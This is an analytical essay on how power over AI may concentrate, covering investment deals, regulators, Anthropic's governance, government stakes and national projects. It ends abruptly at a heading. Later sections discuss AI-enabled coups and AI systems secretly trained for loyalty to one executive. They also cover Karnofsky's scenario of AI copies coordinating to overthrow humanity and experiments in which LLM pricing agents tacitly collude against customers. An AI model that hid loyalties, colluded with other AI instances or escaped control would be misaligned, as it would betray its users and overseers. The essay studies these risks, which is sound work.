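A large company can also absorb a start-up by hiring its leaders and licensing its technology instead of buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, whose chief executive became head of Microsoft AI. Google did the same with Character.AI that August, reportedly for $2.7 billion. Character.AI's former chief executive, Noam Shazeer, became one of three people leading work on Google's Gemini models. FTC staff mentioned both deals because so few people know how to build frontier models. Losing a handful of them can leave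 a start-up unable to compete, even if it keeps its name, customers and money.

Minority stakes are more common than acquisitions, and they increasingly overlap. Amazon and Microsoft have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft has also backed the French developer Mistral. Google owns part of Anthropic, which competes with Google's own DeepMind.

Chip makers also finance their customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Broadcom, which supplies the AI chips Google designs, is financing $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent at 9% interest. Anthropic doesn't have to pay the interest in cash straight away, but unpaid interest is added to the debt. With no payments for five years, a debt of $42 billion would grow to about $65 billion. Such loans let a fast-growing developer get chips it can't yet afford, and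 they make a chip maker's sales depend partly on money it has lent.

### What regulators have decided

FTC staff listed possible harms from the three partnerships: cloud companies might favour their partners when chips were scarce, developers might find it hard to switch suppliers, and the investors might use confidential information to build competing models. Staff did not say whether any of the partnerships broke the law. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, warned that start-ups could lose access to "key AI inputs".

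Two commissioners dissented in part. One of them, Ferguson (2025), stressed in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. He became the FTC's chair a few days later.

In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled that Microsoft's hiring deal with Inflection counted as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company, and then cleared it. In 2025, the CMA decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control. Merger law can therefore cover hiring deals, but it doesn't cover every partnership that gives a large investor a lot of influence.

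The CMA has since opened a broader investigation of Microsoft's position in business software. Adshead (2026), in *The £1,100 lock-in*, describes AI as an important issue in the responses. In the United States, the FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 over possible harm to consumers. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reports that the FTC later demanded records of safety incidents. Neither investigation appears to be about who owns the AI developers or their chips.

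### Shared suppliers, separate rivals

The concern about the partnerships is that independent developers may depend heavily on their suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic, and all three have deals with OpenAI. When chips are short, these suppliers help decide who can train a frontier model. One cloud company wrote internally in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed chips for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts.

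Overlapping stakes might also weaken competition. Amazon owns about 5% of OpenAI, and Rijo reports that its stake in Anthropic can't exceed 12%. If a price war reduced each developer's profit by $1 billion, Amazon could lose up to $170 million as a shareholder, so it would prefer that they not compete on price. But its stakes are small, and its Anthropic shares carry almost no votes. It also sells computing power to both developers, and they would need more of it in a price war.

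But the partnerships have probably increased the number of serious competitors. Anthropic could hardly have caught up with OpenAI and Google without using other companies' data centres. Compute suppliers also have a commercial reason to keep several developers in business, because a single surviving developer could demand very low prices. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said this year that no one model would dominate. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the public wouldn't accept a world that relied on a few companies and models. Both companies are also building their own models.

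This second argument seems stronger for now. In 2023 each partnership looked like the first step towards a takeover, and some of the companies considered one. Three years later both developers have several suppliers, and OpenAI is no longer bound by its exclusive contract. A developer that rents its compute would also struggle to get far ahead in secret, since its suppliers would see how many chips it was using and could refuse to provide more. This check may weaken, because Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

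Google is the company most worth watching because it owns more compute than anyone else and has one of the three leading developers. It is also a shareholder, supplier and potential lender to another of the three, Anthropic, with up to $30 billion of further funding that it can tie to Anthropic's revenue. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic merged, the Herfindahl index for the five developers would rise from 0.22 to 0.32, equivalent to about three equal firms. Regulators would surely examine such a merger, but they might pay less attention if Anthropic slowly became more dependent on Google.

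### Agreements to slow down

Rivals can also act together without owning any part of each other. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them, arguing that a collective slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable and therefore break antitrust law (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

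The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to rivals agreeing to do it together. They may struggle to prove that an agreement exists, because executives can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything. If the plaintiffs do prove it, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

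Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to permit such talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The government has been involved in other cooperation. Technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House on 29 September, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026).

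Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November, proposing that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, but Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, considered that measure easy to game.

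Limits like these would tend to keep power spread out among the companies that accept them. If the leader reaches a limit three months before its nearest rival and has to wait six months, the rival catches up. But the agreement would concentrate power if only the largest companies could afford the safeguards, or if the leader could prove its own safeguards adequate and pass the limit while everyone else waited. It also wouldn't bind developers that didn't join, so a long pause by American companies alone could give a Chinese company the lead.

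Cooperation also carries a risk, because a group of companies that can agree on how capable AI may become, and enforce the agreement, has some of the power that the agreement is supposed to keep from any one of them. The size of that risk depends largely on who makes decisions inside those companies.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's October filing gives an unusually clear answer for one of them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of shares, four of which matter most here:

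| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mostly the public, employees and founders | At most 49.9% of the vote, however many shares exist |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | One share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects a majority of the board |

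Seven of Anthropic's co-founders can give away 98% of their own shares and keep the controlling vote. If most of them can't agree on how to cast that vote, it is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Dina (2026) notes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that another co-founder, Ben Mann, isn't in the group.

The trust is supposed to balance the founders' power. It has five seats, one of them empty, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The trustees choose most of the directors, so they can in principle replace the people who run the company. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He also thinks the trustees look well suited to ordinary corporate governance but less suited to judging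 AI safety.

This arrangement gives Amazon and Google almost no formal control, despite the billions they have invested. It also answers the objection, raised against Kokotajlo's argument, that investors wouldn't let a leading developer give up revenue to pull ahead. Anthropic's public shareholders could sell their shares, but they couldn't outvote the founders. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion, so it wouldn't need to raise more money immediately. If its sales stopped, though, its payments to cloud companies would use up that cash within a few years.

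The founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so a few trustees could eventually have more say over the company than anyone else.

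## Government-backed projects and national control

Anthropic's founders and trustees control the company only as long as a government lets them. A state writes the company law their shares depend on, can tax or buy the firm, and has an army. It also has authority over every developer, cloud company and chip maker in its territory, so it can combine capabilities that are split among competitors. Kokotajlo's secret, tax-funded project was an extreme example, but governments also have more ordinary methods.

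### From grants to nationalisation

In late 2026 the American government was using most of the milder methods, but the methods that would give it direct control of AI developers were still only proposals.

| Method | In use in the United States | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Science programmes and chip subsidies | A "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme |
| Procurement | Military contracts with AI developers | A rule that military AI must come from several suppliers |
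| Equity stakes | 10% of Intel, and stakes in other firms | Stakes of 5% to 50% in AI developers |
| Licensing | None for building or releasing models | Power to block a dangerous model |
| Export controls | Limits on AI chips for China | Wider limits on access to advanced AI |
| Taxation | Ordinary company taxes | A one-time tax paid in shares |
| Compulsory merger | None | A single national project |
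| Nationalisation | None | Public ownership of the AI companies |

The government can become a major owner of a company without a new law, as it did with Intel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the government is now Intel's largest shareholder. It bought the stake with money left over from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip-making, so Congress didn't have to approve new spending. The administration has announced about 30 such deals. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* adds that the administration has also used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, and has turned government loans into shares.

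A government can also get a say in a company without buying much of it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the US government required a "golden share" with special governance rights as a condition of approving the deal.

The US government may take stakes in AI developers next. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes Sam Altman's suggestion that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to American public funds. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, described in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), would make AI companies with annual sales above $200 million hand over half their equity. Trump has also talked about public stakes, but his administration had released no details by July, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

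A 5% stake would give the government little control. Under the Sanders bill, a commission of seven people, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee a 50% stake in every large American AI company. The number of developers and any index of market concentration would stay the same, but the commission could push all the developers in the same direction. Half of Anthropic's ordinary Class A shares would carry at most about a quarter of the vote, so the bill would also give the government board seats and other powers, which matter more here than the size of the stake.

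Sanders wants the public to be able to stop AI developments that would hurt it. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues against this that giving the government a role in company boardrooms would create perverse incentives. According to Roll Call, Sanders's bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs can't be trusted with something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute (2026), in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control. Nationalisation has American precedents. For example, the government took over the railways in December 1917, during the First World War, and gave them back in 1920.

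### Adding developers or merging them

Public money can spread power by helping a new developer compete with the leader, or concentrate it by supporting a merger that removes a rival. Governments often describe both as national projects, so the effect on power depends more on a project's details than on what it is called.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Forethought cites this call as one pressure towards centralisation. But the commission asked for funding and long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would not require any of them to merge.

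The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is probably the closest thing to such a programme so far. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI. The department soon signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies still compete with each other.

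The newest American coordinating body is the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 and which is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the government's head of personnel and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson among the force's members. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds the vice president and the Treasury secretary.

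The task force brings together people who influence military contracts, competition cases and public money, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The announcement gave it no power to merge companies. Ferguson's agency is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so he helps coordinate policy on companies he is supposed to police independently.

China has spent heavily on adding capacity. It set up a 344 billion yuan chip fund in 2024 (about $47 billion) and a 60 billion yuan AI fund in January 2025 (about $8 billion). Local governments also back their own preferred companies. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, now called Z.ai. So far, this looks much more like funding several competitors than building one national project.

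On 16 October 2026, Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

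The draft comes too late to affect the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could give Beijing a way to delay or stop later releases. That would matter a lot outside China, because anyone who wants to run a model close to the best available on their own hardware depends on Chinese developers.

The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, where European companies and researchers could train large models. If the plan worked, it would increase the number of developers.

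The main Gulf project is harder to classify. In May 2025, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company chaired by the country's national security adviser, announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. It expands the world's compute, but OpenAI is one of its operators, so it may strengthen an existing leader more than it creates a new one. It also depends on American export licences. In November 2025, the US government authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each.

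### One national project

A government worried about China might still decide to merge its leading AI developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, but describes the question as very uncertain.

The most obvious attraction of combining American developers into one project is speed. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, three and a half times as many as OpenAI alone. Parrack estimated that an advantage of that size might make research 1.9 times as fast. But mergers are disruptive, and if this one halted progress for six months, the combined project would then need almost seven more months to catch up with where OpenAI would have been on its own. That calculation leaves out what the other four would have discovered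 separately.

A bigger lead over China could make AI safer by giving the United States time to pause at the most dangerous stage. A single project would also end the race between American companies, which gives each of them an incentive to neglect safety. Forethought doubts that either benefit would be large. China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan. Regulation could slow the domestic race without a merger, and competition sometimes improves safety, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems.

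Some critics of the paper think it underrates the danger of having many projects. If each of five projects had an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escaped human control, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one escape. The risks aren't independent, because the developers use similar methods and learn from each other's mistakes. A single project that rushed to beat China could also be riskier than any of the five. Still, this is a serious argument for merging them, and Forethought's conclusion depends partly on its authors' view that the chance of this kind of AI catastrophe is below 10%.

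A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security, but it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it sooner. A very large project could have more weak points than several small ones because it would have more staff and buildings. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies or set strict security standards for them.

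The 2026 break-in at OpenAI is a good reason for government help with security, but it doesn't show that a merger is necessary. Better protection of the weights wouldn't stop distillation. A national project could prevent distillation by selling less access to its models, but this would also leave everyone else with weaker AI.

This is the main reason Forethought opposes a merger. Companies sell their best models because a competitor will take their customers if they don't. A single project would face no such pressure. Its founders could write rules requiring it to sell access and submit to oversight, but those rules would be easier to abandon than customers in a competitive market. Fewer outside experts would be able to recognise wrongdoing. The project and the government would also become closer, because a president with limited attention could give most of it to one project.

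Those who favour a merger sometimes reply that it will happen anyway, because training costs are rising, one developer may pull far ahead, and the government is interested in military technology. Forethought answers that high costs mean fewer projects but not necessarily one, and that governments can use defence contractors. To stop a leader from pulling away, a government could make it sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Two years later, three American developers are within weeks of each other, so rising costs have not yet reduced the field to one project.

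One compromise is for a national project to do only pretraining and safety tests, then pass its models to several companies to adapt and sell. Another is to keep the companies separate but require a central body's approval before they train much more capable models. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* considers having several governments run a project together and includes a draft treaty. That could prevent any one government from controlling the project, though the governments would have to agree on far more than the United States and China do now.

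### When a coup needs fewer people

A small group could take over a government that has a powerful AI project. In the past, seizing a government has required many people's help. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls this kind of restraint an implicit guardrail. For example, most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, and an official who receives an illegal order can make it public.

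A coup that needs fewer people is harder to stop, because fewer people can expose it. If a plot needs 200 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is under 2%. If AI can do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to 82%. These figures are only illustrative, because people don't really decide independently and plotters try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded.

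A robot army could turn out to be disloyal without anyone intending it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis. Its head of state is commander-in-chief and insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. Later he gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

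The danger could also start inside a company. A chief executive whose staff are mostly AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty on until the military bought systems with it. If one developer were far ahead, auditors with weaker AI might not detect it. A group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could also try to seize many military systems at once, especially if the same AI had designed most of them and left the same flaws in each.

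A leader could gain power without using military AI. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With millions of AI workers, a president could investigate every opponent for minor offences while ignoring allies. Forethought also compares AI revenue to oil revenue, which can make a government less accountable because it no longer depends on taxing its citizens. A public fund that paid everyone a dividend might therefore weaken the public's control over the government, unless citizens could enforce their right to the money.

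All this assumes AI far more capable than the systems Forethought knew of in 2025, and most of it assumes that governments and armies use AI widely. A single national project would make nearly every route easier, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect hidden loyalties in AI systems or the tools to resist.

### Keeping control divided

Forethought's safeguards aim to make sure that a would-be dictator always needs somebody else's cooperation:

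- Developers train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or hidden loyalties.
- Independent auditors see the training data and the inside of the model, and security measures apply to senior executives too.
- Armies buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup.
- Developers share their most powerful planning tools with legislators, auditors and other officials, so that the leader's office isn't the only one that has them.

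Fisher develops the last idea. He argues that laws alone won't restrain an executive with superhuman AI, so legislatures and courts need AI that can help them inspect what the executive is doing.

Buying military robots from several suppliers may not be enough to prevent a coup. If three companies each provided a third of an army's robots, a secret loyalty in one company's models would affect only that third. But coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene. To stop a coup, the other two thirds would have to be able and willing to fight.

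Wider access also carries a risk. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups* argues that when advanced hacking tools spread, it takes fewer people to disrupt a country at a critical moment. So Forethought has good reason to want dangerous tools shared with overseers rather than with everybody.

Those who think these fears are exaggerated can point out that no one controls the whole American state now. Congress can refuse to pass a law, as it probably will with the Sanders bill. Several agencies hold the government's stakes in companies. The developers compete, and they rent computers from firms that have their own interests. Courts can also intervene. The Next Web reported in October that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

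This is a fair description of 2026, and it suggests that a sudden seizure of power is unlikely soon. But the divisions are weaker in practice than on paper. The Intel purchase needed no new money from Congress, and the new task force puts the leaders of several agencies in a group that answers to the president.

The best precedent for a court restraining a president is from 1952, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back at once. The Court had no troops to enforce its ruling, so it depended on Truman to obey or, if he refused, on officials and soldiers to choose the law over him. In a government that ran mostly on AI, the outcome could depend on whose orders the AI's developers had trained it to put first.

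## Whether billions of AI instances act as many parties or as one

If millions of firms use AI, many of them would be running copies of the same few models, so power may be less widely spread than it looks. Those copies might behave like separate workers with separate employers, or like one enormous organisation.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the second possibility in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take far more compute than running it, so its developer could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and the copies could earn money to rent more hardware. His numbers no longer look far-fetched, since the upper end of Li and Bye's projection for 2027 is in the same range.

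Karnofsky considered the reply that many companies and governments would have AI and so would balance one another. He answered that this wouldn't help if the AIs had different goals from ours and were willing to coordinate. The outcome would then depend on the number and resources of AIs compared with humans.

But Karnofsky takes this coordination for granted. He openly asks readers to suppose that AI systems "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity", and then works out what would follow. One reader objected that his examples seem to need a central planner with an up-to-date picture of the world and a way to direct copies everywhere, and asked how good that picture would have to be and what alarms the AIs would set off while building it. So a large population of AIs is dangerous in Karnofsky's sense only if something makes it act together.

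### Barnett's replies and his critics

Barnett, who had argued from base rates that one holder rarely gets most of the power, gave several reasons to doubt that anything would.

The simplest reason to expect AI instances to act as many parties is that several developers will train competing systems. This was true in late 2026, when three American companies were weeks apart. One critic expected this to change because the best model is very expensive to build and customers have little reason to pay for a worse one.

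Barnett added that copies of one model will also come to differ, as developers and customers train them further for particular jobs.

He also saw no strong argument that copies would side with each other. Their preferences might be indexical, meaning they refer to whoever holds them. For example, if two identical copies work for different clients and each wants its own client to win the same contract, they want incompatible things.

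Barnett expected AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, so power would concentrate bit by bit, and people would notice the harms and could pull back before they became extreme. He thought humans would probably hand over control while AIs were only modestly better than us at coordinating, so our smarter descendants could deal with anything closer to perfect coordination. This seems like his weakest reply. As one critic pointed out, people have long known about the harms of climate change and ransomware but haven't stopped either. Another asked how Barnett knew the problem would still be solvable after the handover. Barnett said he didn't know, but thought smarter agents with more information would be better placed to find a solution.

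Barnett's last reply was that coordination is hard because large organisations waste effort on communicating and keeping everyone's work in step, and a better theory of rational choice doesn't remove that waste. He was answering the view that similar AIs would cooperate almost automatically, because each could reason that its copies would make the same choice. Patel assumes AI would remove much of this wasted effort when he imagines a firm run by copies of its chief executive.

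Barnett and a critic disagreed partly because they meant different things by "merging". Barnett had written that current AIs can't merge. The critic answered that developers routinely merge models by manipulating their weights, and that two developers could also pool their compute, data and algorithms to train a new model. Barnett had meant two agents becoming one that pursues a combination of both their values, and he doubted that mixing weights reliably does this. The critic then asked why the limits of current AIs should be much evidence about future ones.

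Pooling resources may affect the distribution of power more than combining values does. If two developers train one model together and retire their old ones, there is one fewer independent supplier, regardless of the new model's values.

Another critic thought the AIs could defeat humans without being unified, since Spain conquered much of the Americas while quarrelling with England. Humans could lose this way without the AIs becoming a single power.

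I distinguish three ways AI instances can act as one: they can share dispositions and fail together, they can cooperate deliberately, or one vendor can control them all. Much of the disagreement comes from treating these as a single property.

Failures shared across AI instances needn't empower anyone. Cooperation among instances empowers those instances or the clients they work for, and vendor control over them empowers the vendor.

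### Making the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes, so buying from several vendors may not keep the economy's AI diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models on about 12,000. When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In the larger group the figures were 42% and 13%.

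More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. In the larger group, having the same developer added only about 7 percentage points to this agreement, and having the same base architecture added about 8. Barnett is right that there are several developers, but their models already have a lot in common.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people independently and at random. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably weak, so good independent judges would have turned many of them down too.

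Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while the rate calculated from pairwise correlations was about 2.3%. The number of shared failures is small, and some of those problems may be unusually hard. Still, a firm that keeps three vendors in case one fails may be less protected than it thinks.

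The most striking figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro when they forecast 568 events. This figure is less convincing than it looks, because the paper defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who each gave a fixed probability for every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if they had nothing else in common. The models tested are also old.

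Some evidence points the other way. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. This is the reverse of Kim and colleagues' finding that better models are more alike. Jo argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that any such measurement depends on the models and questions researchers choose, and on how much agreement they expect from independent models. Overall, the evidence suggests that models from different companies often fail together, but nobody has a single number for how often.

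Similarity can also help copies coordinate without exchanging messages. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models and a group of people open-ended prompts, such as "name a city". When they rewarded pairs for giving the same answer, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time and two people 31%. When they rewarded pairs for giving different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time and people only 4%. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

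This weakens Barnett's point about the burden of communication, at least for simple choices. But naming the same city is far simpler than carrying out a joint plan, and the copies' failure to differ when differing was rewarded would hinder any plan that needed a division of labour.

### High prices without an agreement

Pricing is a more realistic test because the agents work for rival firms. Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level without making an agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents couldn't communicate, and the researchers neither suggested collusion nor told either agent that its competitor was an AI.

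Fish and colleagues ran this 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The one that stressed long-run profit brought total profits close to what a monopolist would earn, while the one that mentioned undercutting led to lower prices. When they replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, it charged substantially more, so the prospect of retaliation was probably part of the cause. An updated version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

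A participant in Barnett's discussion had suggested that AIs can't coordinate if they can't send each other messages, but here they coordinated through prices.

However, the effect is fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, mostly using the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

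| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Mixing model sizes had almost no effect, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Differences in goals and information mattered much more, which supports Barnett's view that instances with different jobs will behave differently. Five sellers were enough to bring prices nearly down to the competitive level.

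That number isn't a general rule. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce rather than what to charge. In all three runs, the four largest firms, which together held 95% of the market, produced less than they would have under competition, which kept prices up.

Pricing also depends on what the agents can see. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which the cheaper seller gets all the sales, so sellers have a strong incentive to undercut each other. Agents that saw the full history of their rival's prices and set a new price every period still kept prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods ended up near the competitive level. Further tests in a second market suggested that the difference came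 mostly from the information rather than from how often agents revised their pricing, though individual runs varied a lot.

In all of these experiments, the agents worked for their own firms, as Barnett's point about indexical preferences would predict, but they still ended up acting together against customers. The extra profit went to the firms, so tacit collusion could make many owners of AI richer without uniting their AIs into a single actor.

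### When copies cooperate

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder test. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But suppose the other player is similar enough to make the same switch with probability b. Switching from cooperation to defection is then worth

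b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

on average, which is less than the 2 points from cooperating if b is above one half. This reasoning is controversial, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reason this way. Nine models played the game once after being told how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, with ten samples at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all the modern models defected essentially every time. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at most 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, and stopped cooperating at higher scores.

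The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs, so selfish copies can cooperate if they expect to choose alike. This weakens Barnett's argument that copies might each favour their own situation. But cooperation became much harder with more than two players, which supports his argument about scale, and it would be far harder still with hundreds of millions of copies.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the researchers told them the similarity score came from random coin tosses or dice rolls. Cooperation based on a meaningless score could break down as models improve, and until then somebody could exploit it by lying about the score.

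Telling a model that it is playing against itself has unpredictable effects. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a game in which each could put up to 10 points a round into a shared pot. In one set of games, the researchers told GPT-4o to put collective welfare first and Claude Sonnet 4 to maximise its own points. When they falsely told each model that it was playing against itself, GPT-4o gave about 2 points less per round and Sonnet nearly 4 points more. After they reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the rules, GPT-4o gave about 1 point less and Sonnet's change almost disappeared, so the effect does not look like a stable loyalty between copies.

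### What the vendor can change

A vendor controls the AI copies it rents out, whatever their attitudes toward each other. A firm that rents AI through a vendor's service doesn't have the weights and usually doesn't have the chips. The vendor can retrain the model, change its standing instructions, raise the price or refuse service, and it can do any of these to every customer at once.

This already happens in small ways. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. That June, after reports that OpenAI planned to acquire the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models at short notice.

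Suppose a million firms each run 100 instances, and three vendors each supply a third of the firms. Each firm uses a millionth of the instances, but each vendor can alter or withdraw a third of them. The vendors' share is more relevant to a decisive advantage, because a firm's AI workforce is of little use in a conflict with the company that can switch it off.

A firm that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own chips is in a much stronger position, although it will fall behind if it never gets a newer model. If it rents the chips, the cloud company can still cut it off.

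Vendor control also means that a central organisation already reaches every copy, a point missing from Karnofsky's argument. People run that organisation today, but an AI that gained control of it, as Kokotajlo imagined, would not need to persuade millions of copies one by one to cooperate.

Competition limits this power for now, because customers could switch to a rival if the vendor cut them off. The vendor would find it even harder to use the instances against their users, because it would have to train them to do so without its staff or auditors finding out. But if one developer got far ahead, customers would have no comparable alternative, and AI that looked widely spread would depend on a single company.

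### Drexler's services

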